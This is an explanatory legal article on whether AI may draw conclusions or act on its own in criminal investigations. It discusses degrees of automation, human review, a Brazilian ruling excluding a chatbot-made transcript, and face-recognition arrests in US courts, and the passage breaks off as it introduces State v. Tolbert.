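# May AI reach conclusions or investigate on its own in criminal cases, and what should procedural law require?

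## What does it mean for a machine to reach a conclusion or investigate on its own?

Criminal procedure is the law governing how the state finds out whether a person committed a crime, and what it may do to that person in the meantime. Its rules cover when police may stop, search and arrest people, when prosecutors may bring a charge, and how sure a court must be before it convicts. Legislators and judges wrote nearly all of these rules with human decision-makers in mind. In that tradition, it is an officer who suspects someone, and a court can ask the officer to explain why.

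Police now also get suspicions from software. A program may report that the face in a video belongs to a named man, that a car's route looks like a drug courier's, or that a muffled recording contains a threat. Lawyers disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with acting on such a report. Some think only the tool's accuracy matters. Others think it is a problem if only the machine has drawn the conclusion, however accurate the tool is. To follow this dispute, readers need to know where in a case these conclusions appear and how much of the work the software has done.

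### The stages of a criminal case

A case normally begins with suspicion. Someone reports a break-in, or an officer notices a forced door, and police start asking questions, reading records and collecting camera footage. They need little justification for this because these steps intrude little on anyone. They need more for coercive measures, which are imposed whether or not the person agrees, such as a stop in the street, a search of a home or an arrest. In the United States, an officer needs reasonable suspicion for a brief stop, which means specific facts that the officer can name. An arrest or a search warrant requires probable cause, a higher standard. English law requires reasonable grounds to suspect before an arrest.

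The next step is the charge, or formal accusation. *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) sets out the charging test for serious offences. The Crown Prosecution Service must find enough admissible and reliable evidence for a "realistic prospect of conviction", and must also think that a prosecution is in the public interest. A guilty verdict at trial requires a higher standard of proof, beyond reasonable doubt.

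So the state needs more justification the more it does to a person. Outside scrutiny also increases, but later and less evenly. Nobody outside the police checks an early hunch. A judge may read a warrant application, usually without hearing from the suspect. The defence gets its full chance to question witnesses and call experts only at trial, and a defendant who pleads guilty is sentenced without a trial. A machine conclusion that enters a case early can therefore do considerable good or harm before anyone able to test it has heard of it.

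### Leads and evidence

Police use a lot of information that a court would not accept, and they would solve few crimes without it. If an anonymous caller says "try the man at number 14", the police have a lead, which is information that helps them decide where to look but does not by itself justify acting against a person. Evidence is what a party presents to a court to prove a fact, and the other side can challenge it.

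Whether a software result is a lead or evidence depends on what people do with it. A model statute drafted by the Policing Project, a group at New York University School of Law, separately mentions using AI to establish leads, to corroborate suspicion and to write police reports. The separation is useful because these uses have different consequences. If detectives treat a wrong face match as a lead and check it properly, they lose an afternoon. If they already half suspect the man, they may arrest him because of the same match. And once software has drafted the report, the prosecutor and the judge will read the software's wording.

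### From retrieval to action

A machine conclusion is a statement about a person or event that software infers from data, rather than data it merely stores, copies or retrieves. *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a British government factsheet, also defines AI as a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", including predictions, recommendations and decisions.

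A car's record of its speed is only a measurement, but *Robot Testimony?*, by Silverman, Arnold and Gless, calls an alert that the driver is drowsy "evaluative data" because it combines data with an evaluation by the machine. The paper discusses a Swiss prosecution in which the authorities argued that a driver should have known he was unfit to drive, since the car's assistants had set off several alerts. Andrea Roth's chapter *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* likens such outputs to expert opinions. The comparison is apt, although a drowsiness detector can't take the witness stand as an expert can.

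Five levels are enough to describe how far software takes over an investigation: retrieving, sorting, inferring, recommending and acting.

In an invented burglary, someone forces the back door of a hardware shop at about three on a Tuesday morning and steals several thousand pounds' worth of power tools. A camera in the yard records a man's badly lit face and a white van. Detective Osei has the case, and she will end up investigating a man named Keller.

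If the software only *retrieves*, Osei asks a number-plate database for every white van that passed the two nearest cameras between two and four o'clock, and gets a list of sixty. She works through it, rings the owners, and learns that Keller has no good reason for having been there and has started selling drills online. The software has found what she asked for. Osei alone has judged that Keller is probably the burglar. (Even retrieval rests on a little inference, because a plate reader has to turn a picture into letters and may take a B for an 8.)

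Software can also *sort*. In this version of the case, it ranks the sixty vans by how near each came to the shop and how close to three o'clock, and Keller's comes first. Osei checks the top five and stops because Keller looks promising. It is still Osei who thinks he did it, but the ranking ruled out the other fifty-five drivers without her considering them, and one of them may be the burglar. The Dutch police have a roughly similar tool. The Algorithm Register's *Police* page, part of a public list of government algorithms, describes a system named BEAR that categorises sentences in documents and so determines which documents get attention first.

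With *inference*, the software adds a claim about Keller that nobody had made before. It compares the face from the yard with two million custody photographs and returns Keller's at the top of a short list, with a similarity score of 0.91. Software has now produced the conclusion that the man in the yard is Keller. Osei may compare the two pictures herself and agree, but she already knows the software's answer. Or she may just copy the name into her file, in which case the software's judgment is the only one made. She still has to decide whether the man in the yard is the burglar, but that is a short step when he was beside a forced door at three in the morning.

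Taka and colleagues note that tools of this type produce probabilities across the possible answers instead of a single answer, so somebody has to choose the score at which a resemblance counts as a match. A score of 0.91 does not mean there is a 91% chance that the man is Keller. If one innocent face in 500,000 scores that high by chance, a search of two million photographs will turn up about four innocent people on average, whether or not the burglar's picture is in the collection.

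A system that *recommends* combines the face match, the van, the drills and an old conviction, ranks Keller as the likeliest suspect, proposes a search of his flat and drafts the warrant application. Osei reads the draft, finds it sensible and signs. She has judged that Keller did it only in the thin sense that her name is on the application. She actually judged that the software's case looks reasonable, which is a different question from who burgled the shop and a much easier one to say yes to.

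Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, expects that police will soon ask a model for the most likely suspect and then work backwards to check whether the answer is right. "We've never started with an answer and made people work backwards," he said in Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* (June 2026). That is slightly too strong, because an informant's tip also starts with a name, though an informant rarely supplies the supporting argument as well.

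Finally, the software may *act*. Because of the match, it adds Keller's number plate to a watch list, requests location records for his phone, and alerts the nearest patrol to stop the van. This is automated investigation, in which software selects, searches, monitors or questions without an officer deciding on each step. When the constable pulls Keller over, she knows only what the alert contains, and no person has yet judged that he did anything.

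Real tools can span more than one of these degrees. Another Dutch system on the same register retrieves police reports from seven categories and then assesses whether each one concerns sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. A machine can also investigate without reaching a conclusion about anyone, as when a program monitors ten thousand cars for a week and flags none of them. It can reach a conclusion within an investigation that a human runs, as when a detective orders a face match. A rule written for machine conclusions therefore does not automatically cover machine investigations, or the reverse.

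### What a human in the process does

Agencies that use such software usually promise that a human stays involved, but that can mean quite different arrangements. In the strictest, known as having a "human in the loop", a person must approve each result before it is used. The Australian Federal Police has committed to something like this. According to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police* (2026), which follows changes in the force's public statement on AI, a person must review outputs before use. In the burglary, Osei would have to confirm the match to Keller before the police could use it.

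Under supervision, the software runs by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An operator who sees forty alerts an hour go out to patrols can cancel the one for Keller's van if she notices in time that something is wrong. In another arrangement, a person reviews the software's work only afterwards, as when an auditor samples last month's alerts or a judge examines the stop after Keller complains. Later review can free Keller and improve the software, but it cannot undo the stop. Agencies can combine these arrangements. According to Stateline, a framework from the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, calls for a similar combination of operators who can override outputs and continuing checks on performance.

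None of this guarantees that a human made the inference. Suppose Osei uploads the picture from the yard, an analyst forwards the match, an inspector authorises the operation and a constable makes the arrest. A police spokesman can truthfully say that four officers took part. But if none of them compared the faces, then no human worked out who the man in the picture is, and the software's output is the only ground for placing Keller in the yard.

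A rough test is to ask each officer why they believe it was Keller. If every answer ends in "the system matched him", then there has been no human review, in the sense of an examination by a person who can see the underlying material and has the authority to reject the result. (Whether a statute would call the arrest "solely automated" is a separate legal question.)

Officers constantly act on conclusions they did not draw themselves. A constable who arrests a man because a fingerprint examiner identified him has not compared any prints, but the examiner has, and a court can question the examiner about it. When software matches a face, there may be no person who made the comparison for a court to question.

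The chain gets longer when one program's output feeds another. Taka and colleagues give the examples of software that summarises a transcript other software made from a recording, and a tool that builds offender profiles from hate-speech topics another tool extracted from text. A prosecutor who reads the summary carefully is checking only the last program's output. Evdoxia Taka warned in Statewatch's *England and Wales*, an August 2026 article, that a tool that generates text could inadvertently add something to a witness statement, make a weak case look stronger, and so lead to a charge when the case should have been dropped.

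Researchers led by Northumbria University concluded in June 2026 that the human in the loop often exists in name only. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) illustrates how this can happen. One participant at a meeting of American police leaders described staff accepting outputs without scrutiny, although nobody had decided to stop reviewing them. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine produces, presumably contributes. The institute advises designing human oversight into the workflow by deciding where the check takes place, who is accountable for a wrong output and how staff document the review.

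### What police use in 2026

A Northumbria-led project has mapped AI tools in England and Wales in unusual detail. It lists 70 across policing, prosecution, prisons and probation, of which 27 are live. The university counts about 34 others at trial or pilot stage, while Statewatch counts 27 in trials and more than a dozen in experiments or of unknown status. Just over half of the tools come from commercial vendors. Statewatch counts 41 that can analyse material (match a face, transcribe a call), 19 that can combine inputs to predict or profile, and 28 that can generate new content. Some can do more than one of these. Most of the activity is in community policing, intelligence and investigation, the part of a case that gets the least outside scrutiny.

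*PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, a government announcement of 10 June 2026, launched a national centre with £75 million over three years. Up to ten forces will pilot tools that triage and summarise digital evidence, and the government wants every force to have them in 2027. It is also paying for 40 more live facial recognition units, which compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. This is already a modest form of automated investigation, because no officer chooses which faces the software checks. Each force's chief officer still decides whether to use AI at all.

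Evidence on American use is patchier. The National Policing Institute reports that 83% of the agencies at its April 2026 meeting had formally deployed an AI tool, but the figure probably counts individual participants, since only 13 agencies attended and no number of them makes 83%. The agencies were mostly from the West Coast, and the event was invitation-only, hosted and partly funded by Microsoft. In October 2025, the public radio station WCMU (2025) reported on a University of Michigan survey of law enforcement leaders, in which only 10% used facial recognition and 3% used AI or other predictive tools, though about half expected to adopt each. The survey is probably a better guide to ordinary departments, even though it is now a year old.

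Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (January 2026) reported that AI increasingly shapes whom police stop, where they patrol, how they write reports and how they analyse evidence. News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* found much the same range of uses in New Jersey in September, from searching old case files to following people and cars across a city's cameras. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the FBI had nine uses of AI in 2025 that the government classes as high-impact, including facial recognition, and that the bureau had not finished the required assessments of bias, safety and performance.

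Much everyday use is more modest. The Dutch police have run their own chatbot since May 2026. It answers officers' questions about internal documents and summarises text, according to the Algorithm Register's *Police GPT* page. The Australian Federal Police lists transcription, translation and object recognition as uses of AI. Most of these tools retrieve, sort, infer or draft. In "agentic policing", one system would draw on camera networks and other data to generate leads and identify suspects. Stateline's report describes this as still in the near future.

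It is hard for outsiders to tell how close police are to letting AI investigate on its own, because forces do not disclose everything. The Australian force withholds detailed use cases to protect its capabilities. The British government has promised a public register of police AI, with a first version by autumn 2026, but expects the exemptions in freedom-of-information law to apply to its contents.

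## Is the problem the tool, or a conclusion reached without a human?

One police use of AI is unusually well documented because a defendant in Brazil challenged it up to the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), the country's highest court for non-constitutional federal law. Prosecutors accuse him of calling someone "macaco", or monkey, at a football stadium, which would be the crime of racial insult. A cameraman filmed the moment. The state's forensic laboratory, the Instituto de Criminalística, analysed the speech and did not find the articulation that the word would require.

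The police then turned to their intelligence centre, where an investigator asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, and Perplexity, an AI search service, to transcribe the video's audio "faithfully, in full". The resulting "Technical Report" concluded that the man had said "macaco", and the prosecutor relied on it in the charge.

### How the court ruled

The defence lost repeatedly before the STJ excluded the AI report. According to the STJ's *Recurso em Habeas Corpus nº 229579* (2025), a decision in a parallel appeal, the trial judge accepted the charge on 21 August 2025 and refused to remove the report from the file. São Paulo's state court also refused, because its judges saw no sign that the report was made secretly or fraudulently, thought it could aid the investigation, and left its value as evidence for a later stage. In December the STJ declined to hear one defence petition and then dismissed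 another as a repetition. On 7 April 2026, in HC 1.059.475-SP, the STJ's Fifth Panel unanimously barred the prosecution from using the report as evidence.

*Informativo da jurisprudência dos Tribunais Superiores* (2026), a digest of court rulings compiled by the Polícia Civil de Santa Catarina, another state's police force, reproduces the court's summary of its reasons. The judges first rejected most of the defence's arguments. They held that the report was not unlawful evidence, because the police had broken no rule of criminal law in making it. The chain of custody, the documented handling of evidence from collection to trial, was intact. Nobody disputed that the police had preserved the videos properly, and the complaint was only about the software's analysis of them. The police had also not bypassed the code's rules on official experts, because the report was a mere document, not an expert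 examination.

The judges still rejected the report because it lacked what they called minimum epistemic reliability: it had no support in science, technique or experience from which anyone could rationally infer what the man had said. Generative AI sometimes hallucinates, producing false statements that look trustworthy, and the judges believed that these programs process text, not sound waves. The chatbots had also given only an answer, while the laboratory had shown every step of its reasoning. A Brazilian judge may depart from an official expert's findings, but doing so here required a sound technical or scientific reason, and nobody had offered one. The judges also saw confirmation bias in how the authorities kept looking after the laboratory failed to find the expected word.

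Both sides of the dispute can cite this ruling. The summary describes the question as whether to admit a report made "without the scrutiny of human rationality", which sounds like an objection to leaving people out. But almost every reason that follows concerns the tool or the way police used it. People were also involved. An investigator prepared the report, a prosecutor based a charge on it, and judges at two levels let it stand. The STJ complained that all of these authorities had preferred the software's answer to the laboratory's. The summary does not mention anyone who listened to the clip and explained why the laboratory was wrong.

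Six months earlier, another panel of the same court had excluded evidence on very similar grounds in a case that did not involve a computer. In STJ's *Recurso em Habeas Corpus nº 167478* (2025), a murder case, the prosecution had filed a letter that a medium claimed to have written for the dead victim. In the letter, the victim supposedly told his parents that what happened to him had been meant for someone else, which fitted the prosecution's theory that the gunman had mistaken his car for another. The judges held that evidence must be reliable as well as lawful. They found the letter lawful but unreliable, and held that it could serve as notice of a crime but not as proof.

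The April summary does not cite the spirit letter, but the letter shows that human involvement may do little to make evidence reliable. Police had questioned the medium, interviewed his mother and collected samples of his handwriting. None of this helped, because the problem was how he claimed to have got his information. Because the letter was unreliable rather than unlawful, the court held that Brazil's rule excluding evidence derived from unlawful evidence did not apply. If the same is true of chatbot reports, police may still follow leads from a chatbot and use the evidence they find.

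The two cases differ in who would have weighed the evidence. The murder case was going to a jury, and the judges worried that the letter might sway jurors, who don't explain their verdicts, in ways nobody could check. Brazilian juries try only intentional crimes against life, so a professional judge, who must explain the verdict, would decide the stadium case. The Fifth Panel still barred the AI report, and it had some reason to, since professional judges had already accepted the report twice.

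### Can these programs process sound?

The court's claim about sound waves is wrong for Gemini. Google's technical report on the first Gemini models, from December 2023, describes a system that takes in audio directly, which preserves nuances that a transcript would lose. Google's developer documentation gives the rate as 32 tokens (the small units into which a model divides its input) per second of sound. The police used Gemini in 2025, so the premise was already out of date when the judges adopted it.

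Perplexity is harder to judge because it passes requests to models from several companies. If it first turns a recording into text and gives the model only that text, the court's description is fair for that model. The summary does not include which versions the investigator used or how the clip reached them.

The judges also believed that such tools answer from patterns in their training and do not consult databases in real time, but Perplexity's main function is to search the web. Searching may even do harm in this task, because if newspapers have reported that prosecutors accuse a man of saying "macaco", a search can bring the accusation into the transcript.

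Still, a transcription program processes sound differently from a phonetician. A phonetician looks for the physical traces of particular speech sounds and can report that the recording is inconclusive. A transcription program looks for the most probable words, given the sound and its context. This works very well with clear dictation. When the sound is bad, the program relies more on context, and in an angry exchange at a football match the context makes an insult likely whether or not the man uttered one.

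Much of the ruling holds despite the mistake. The chatbots might have invented the word. Nobody had shown that they could settle a disputed word in a noisy recording, they gave no reasoning that an expert could check, and the police consulted them only after the official examination had gone against the prosecution. But the suggestion that such programs are inherently unsuited to phonetic work does not hold. Whether a particular program can do it has to be tested, and the answer may change with each new model. The judges partly allowed for this by writing that the tools do not process sound waves "at the present moment".

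Lower courts will have to decide how far the ruling reaches, because the headline of its summary covers any report that a police investigator produces with generative AI, while the reasons mostly concern one muffled word. If an investigator used Gemini to summarise ten thousand seized text messages, the headline would exclude Gemini's summary. But the complaint about sound would not apply, there would be no contrary laboratory report, and a sceptical lawyer could compare the summary with the messages. It would be odd to treat the two reports alike. The question has some practical importance because the Blavatnik School of Government (2026) at Oxford describes Brazil as a global leader in adopting AI in criminal justice, with prosecutors who already use it to analyse video.

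### The case for judging the tool

The ruling is easiest to defend on the view that a machine's conclusion is legitimate when the tool is reliable and fit for the task. An innocent person needs an investigation not to implicate him by mistake, and if it does, it is no comfort that a human made the mistake. Courts already rely on instruments for the same reason. They ask whether a breathalyser works and whether the officer used it properly, not whether it exercised judgment.

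It also lets us say fairly exactly what was missing in the stadium case. Suppose testers play a transcription program 200 noisy clips. The speaker says the insult in 100 of them and something that sounds like it in the other 100. The program writes down the insult for 80 clips in the first group and 40 in the second. The insult is then only twice as likely to appear in the transcript when the speaker said it as when he did not. If the other evidence put the probability that he said it at 50%, the transcript would raise it to two in three, which is far too low for a conviction. If the program had written down the insult for 99 clips in the first group and 1 in the second, the same transcript would raise the probability from 50% to 99%.

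If the program writes down the insult equally often in both groups, its transcript carries no information. The police had no such figures for Gemini or Perplexity, so nobody could tell whether their answer was strong evidence or worthless. The court did not use numbers in its reasoning, but comparing these rates is a natural way to understand a minimum of reliability.

Good test results are not enough, though, because police can misuse a good tool. If each attempt to transcribe a clip has a 10% chance of wrongly producing the insult, and police make up to four independent attempts, stopping when they get the word they want, the chance of a false result is about 34%. Attempts on the same bad recording are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower. The manufacturer's error rate would still be 10%, because the extra errors come from the investigators' choice of when to stop.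 This is roughly what the Brazilian judges meant by confirmation bias. Assessing reliability therefore requires examining the whole procedure, including the attempts that police left out of the file.

Critics of this view reply that error rates describe groups, while a criminal court has to judge one person. Somebody must decide how many errors are tolerable and whether the recording in the case resembles those used to test the tool, since a program that works very well on television interviews may be useless on recordings from a stadium. Test results cannot settle these questions, because the answers depend on how much risk of a wrongful conviction to accept. The critics are right that people must decide when to rely on a tool, but it does not follow that a person must repeat the tool's work in every case.

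### The case for a human decision

Others think that a person should make the inference, or at least the decision, even where a machine would do it well. The usual argument is that people notice mistakes that machines miss. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson conceded that this argument will weaken as machines improve, so they looked for one that would hold even if machines outperformed people.

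They found it in what they call role-reversibility. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should also be open to judgment, so that judge and judged could in principle change places. A juror who votes to convict knows that she lives under the same law and could one day be a defendant herself. This gives her a reason to take the decision seriously, and it makes the verdict a decision that citizens make about one another as equals. A program has no such stake, since nobody can prosecute or imprison it. They accept, half in jest, that the law will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

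No error rate can refute this argument, but it concerns who should judge guilt, and most machine conclusions are about something smaller. Nobody trusts a breathalyser's readings less because the device could never be in the defendant's position. So the argument has to distinguish supplying a fact from passing judgment, which is hard in the stadium case. A racial insult consists largely of the word, so once a court accepts that the man said "macaco" to the victim, there is not much left to decide. A face match in a burglary usually leaves more open. It therefore seems sensible for defenders of human judgment to ask how much of the case the machine's conclusion settles, because the more it settles, the less a human's signature on the verdict means.

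In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and concluded that none of them supports one. The grounds were that a human might be more accurate, that the person affected has an interest in taking part and in hearing reasons, that the state should act on reasons specific to the individual, and that machine decisions may harm people other than the one they concern. Where machines are technically able to do the job, Huq would mostly give people a right to a *well-calibrated* machine decision. A tool is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its record, so that about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

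Huq's proposal supports judging the tool, and it raises a problem for those who defend a right to a human decision. If human decision-makers turn out to be less accurate than the machine, that right will lead to more mistakes, including some against innocent people. Defenders of human judgment can answer that a tool's calibration gives the accused nothing to argue against. When an officer has given reasons, the accused can challenge them, and sometimes the officer will see that they were bad. That is a real advantage of human decisions, provided the officer has reasons of his own.

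Brazil has a version of the right, at least for judges. Oliveira and Ramos (2026), in *AI-generated evidence*, explain that a 2025 resolution of the National Justice Council, which oversees the judiciary, forbids AI to replace judges. It also treats tools that analyse evidence as high-risk, so courts must have them technically audited and guard against bias. The two lawyers published their overview a week after the stadium ruling and do not discuss it, but the case shows the resolution's limits. The resolution governs the courts' own systems, and in this case the police used the chatbots. The trial judge read the AI report, accepted the charge and kept the report in the file, so a human made every decision that the resolution reserves for a human.

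### The case for letting the accused fight back

On a third view, who made the inference matters less than whether the accused can challenge it. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend a right to contest automated decisions in general, not only in criminal cases. Such a right is appealing in a criminal trial because a court can't tell from outside whether a tool is sound or whether a human reviewer did more than approve its output. The police and the vendor both have reason to claim that the tool and the review were adequate. The defendant has the strongest motive to find out if they weren't, so procedure should give him what he needs to do so.

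Much of the defence's argument in Brazil was about what he needs. As the STJ records, the lawyers objected that the AI report came with no metadata and no hash (a short code computed from a file; the code changes if anyone alters the file). They also objected that nothing allowed the result to be reproduced or audited. These objections matter with a chatbot because chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, and companies update them often. A defence expert who repeats the investigator's request months later may get a different answer, and cannot tell whether the program, the settings or chance caused the difference. A rival phonetician, by contrast, could go through the laboratory's report step by step and point to the measurement she disagreed with.

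The Fifth Panel did not accept that the chain of custody was broken, but other Brazilian decisions come closer to the defence's argument. Oliveira and Ramos describe a 2024 case in which the same court required complete documentation of how police had acquired WhatsApp screenshots from a phone. They also describe a Santa Catarina case in which a candidate for the military police offered a video edited with ChatGPT to prove that she was fit enough. The judge rejected the video because there were no editing logs, technical report or other way to trace what the software had done, which shows that the demand for traceability also applied to a citizen using AI against the state.

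The Brazilian scholars Marcelo Wordell Gubert, Flavia Piccinin Paz and Mariana Ferreira de Almeida go further in CONPEDI's *Direito Penal, Processo Penal e Constituição III* (2026), a volume of conference papers. They conclude that courts should admit algorithmic evidence only under strict controls, with transparency, verifiability, explainability and human supervision. They usefully apply the idea of *metaprova*, or evidence about evidence, such as the custody record that shows whether a sample is what police claim it is. Test results and logs of a chatbot's use would serve the same purpose for a machine's conclusion. But this list of requirements gives courts no guidance on what to do when one is not met, for instance when a tool is verifiable but nobody can explain how it works.

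That case is probably the normal one. Sampaio, in a paper on digital evidence, counts the lack of interpretability among the risks of using AI to prove facts. It is a risk, and an explanation of how the tool works would help the defendant, but he can challenge the tool without one. He can run it on fifty stadium recordings whose words are already known and show the court how often it gets them wrong. For this test, the defence needs access to the same version of the tool, which a trade secret or an update can prevent. Brazil's National Justice Council (CNJ) recommends a similar approach when it asks auditors of the courts' AI to examine how outputs correlate with inputs.

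One limit of contestation is that the chance to challenge bad evidence does not make the evidence any better, as the spirit letter shows. The defence argued that nobody could cross-examine a dead man, but the letter would have been worthless even if the defence had been given every chance to question the medium, test the handwriting and call experts.

The other limit on the right to contest is the time and legal work it takes. An investigator can get a transcript from a chatbot in minutes. Getting it removed took the Brazilian defendant nearly eight months from the trial judge's refusal, and his lawyers went to three levels of court and filed two petitions at the highest. Many defendants would have given up, or pleaded guilty in systems that reward a plea, so the right would not have helped them. It also comes too late to prevent an arrest.

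### Four versions of the stadium case

The three views are easier to compare if we keep the recording, the accusation and the transcript the same and vary only whether the tool is *sound* and whether there is *real review*. The tool is sound if testers have tried it on many recordings from noisy stadiums and found that it rarely errs. Real review means that a phonetician listens to the recording before she sees the transcript, reaches her own finding, and can reject the machine's. Without real review, an officer reads the transcript and signs it. In each case, may a court treat the machine's conclusion as proof that the man said the word?

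| | Judge the tool | Require human judgment | Let the accused contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound tool, real review | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the defence can test the tool and question the phonetician |
| Sound tool, no real review | Yes | No | Yes, if the defence can test the tool |
| Unsound tool, real review | No, though the phonetician's finding may count | Only as far as the phonetician agrees | No, though her finding may count if the defence can question her |
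| Unsound tool, no real review | No | No | No, provided the defence manages to expose the tool |

The actual case matches the bottom row, or comes close. Nobody had shown that the tool was sound, and nobody in the file had independently confirmed its output. The result is unacceptable under all three views, so the ruling cannot settle the disagreement between them. Barring an untested chatbot's transcript does not show how a court would treat a transcript from a tested one.

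When the tool is unsound but a human really reviews the evidence, there is less disagreement than one might expect. If the phonetician reaches her own finding, that finding is the evidence, and the court can disregard the transcript. But it matters a great deal whether she listens to the recording before reading the transcript. *Interpretation of a Crisis Call* (Fraser et al., 2011) studied a disputed phrase in a recorded emergency call and found that many listeners heard the phrase once someone had suggested it, and continued to hear it afterward. A phonetician who reads "macaco" before listening may hear "macaco" too. If so, she will sincerely report that she agrees with the machine, and the court will believe it has two pieces of evidence when it has one. Her method also needs testing, because people who insist on human judgment sometimes overlook how often it is wrong.

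The views differ most over the reliable tool whose output no one reviews. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tool gets one stadium clip in 500 wrong and phoneticians get one in 20 wrong. Someone who looks only at the tool will accept the transcript and suspect that compulsory review adds errors, because a phonetician who disagrees with the tool will usually be wrong. Someone who demands human judgment will reject it, because no person has worked out what the man said and the word is nearly the whole offence. For someone who wants the defence to be able to contest the evidence, the answer depends on facts the table omits. They will accept the transcript if the defence can run its own clips through the same version of the tool, but not if the vendor keeps the tool secret and the defence has to take the error rate on trust, however low it is.

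Even here the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument is about who passes judgment, and in this version of the case a human judge still does. She can weigh the transcript against the victim's account, what bystanders heard and what the defendant says. If she does this seriously, and could acquit in spite of the transcript, then role-reversibility is arguably satisfied, and the transcript is much like a breathalyser reading. The objection applies fully only where there is no other evidence and the judge has no practical way to doubt the machine. The two sides then disagree about principle, and better testing will not resolve that.

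This disagreement has mattered little so far in cases like the one in Brazil. Both sides would reject an untested tool, because it has no known error rate and gives a reviewer little to check and the defence little to challenge. Reformers who distrust all such tools can therefore support the same rules for now as those who distrust only bad ones, and the Fifth Panel could bar the report without choosing between the two views. Courts will have to choose once someone presents a transcription tool that has passed its tests.

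## Can a machine's conclusion justify an arrest or a search?

The Brazilian ruling was about proof at trial. An arrest or a home search requires only probable cause, so a machine's conclusion too weak to convict anyone might still justify either. American courts have begun to rule on this, mostly in cases where police knew of a crime and used a face search to find out who did it.

### How a face search works

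In the invented burglary, Detective Osei's badly lit picture from the yard is the *probe image*, the picture of an unknown person that she gives to the system. She chooses the frame and may crop or brighten it, which can change the result.

The software turns the face into a *template*, a list of numbers. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the ACLU and three allies filed in an Ohio murder case, quotes a court that called the template a map of distances between facial features. That description fits older systems. In current ones, a neural network produces several hundred numbers, most of which do not correspond to anything a person could name. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people.

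The software then compares the probe's template with the template of every photograph in a database. For each photograph it calculates a *similarity score*, which measures only how alike the two lists of numbers are. A common method treats the lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them. If templates had only two numbers, a probe of (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96 against a photograph with (0.8, 0.6) and 0.60 against one with (1, 0), so the first photograph would be the better match.

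Finally, the software ranks the best-scoring pictures in a *candidate list*, and an officer or analyst picks one person from it or no one. As the ACLU points out, the right person can be anywhere on the list. He may also be missing from it because the probe is too poor or the database has no picture of him. A Detroit police employee testified that searches there could return 10, 100 or even 500 candidates. Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches to police, advertises more than 70 billion images from the internet, about eight for every person alive. A collection that large is more likely to include the burglar, but it is also more likely to include people who look like him.

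The software infers which people in the database most resemble the man in the yard. An analyst normally then picks Keller and concludes that he is the man, unless the police have set the system to return a single name. By the time the result reaches a judge, both steps may be described only as "identified".

In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the best face recognition algorithms put the right person first in more than 99% of searches that start from a good mugshot, so the ACLU overstates the problem when it calls the technology inherently unreliable. But police seldom have a good mugshot of an unknown suspect. They have stills from shop cameras, in which the face is small, blurred and turned away, and errors are much more common with such pictures. The brief's claim that software alone would misidentify people 96% of the time rests on a former Detroit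 police chief's estimate from 2020, not a test result. The brief also cites a 2019 NIST study in which some algorithms misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men, though the gap varied a great deal between algorithms.

### Osorio v. Kilmer

The clearest ruling on arrests came from a federal court in Kentucky in November 2026. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face match. ID Tech dates the arrest to 2024, but accounts differ. Osorio showed he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025. He then sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer of the Florence Police Department, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

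Osorio says that the department's policy allowed face recognition only as a source of leads, not as sufficient proof of identity. Such a policy would be normal in Kentucky. State law, in FindLaw's *Kentucky Revised Statutes*, requires police to adopt a policy before they use the technology and to file it with the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet. Under the cabinet's model policy, a search result is not a positive identification and does not establish probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant. An officer who breaks a policy does not automatically violate the Constitution, but he will find it harder to argue that he had no warning.

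Kilmer denied wrongdoing and claimed qualified immunity, an American doctrine that protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". An officer with a warrant can usually point to a judge's approval of the arrest, but Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have got one if he had fully explained how he arrived at Osorio's name.

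The judge asked for corroboration, which is different from human review. A detective who compares the two photographs and agrees with the software has reviewed its conclusion but has no new evidence. A phone record that places the suspect at the bank would be new evidence. Read literally, the ruling forbids an arrest based on a match alone, even if five officers have studied the faces. It also makes no exception for accurate tools, so it is closer to the view that a machine's conclusion alone is never enough. It is hard to tell whether Meredith would apply the same rule to a tool with an excellent record, since ID Tech does not report any evidence about how accurate this one was.

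The ruling also came very early in the case. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a lawsuit, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Nobody has yet proved that Kilmer relied on the software alone. He may still win if he had other evidence, and he can raise immunity again later. Other courts are free to disagree with a single trial judge. Still, detectives elsewhere who treat a match as an identification should probably note that Meredith did not accept Kilmer's argument that the case should end because no clearly established law forbade what he did.

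### State v. Tolbert

Osorio claims that the match was the only evidence against him. In *State v. Tolbert*, a murder prosecution in Cleveland, Ohio, police had other evidence, and the courts have found it much harder to decide how much weight to give the match.

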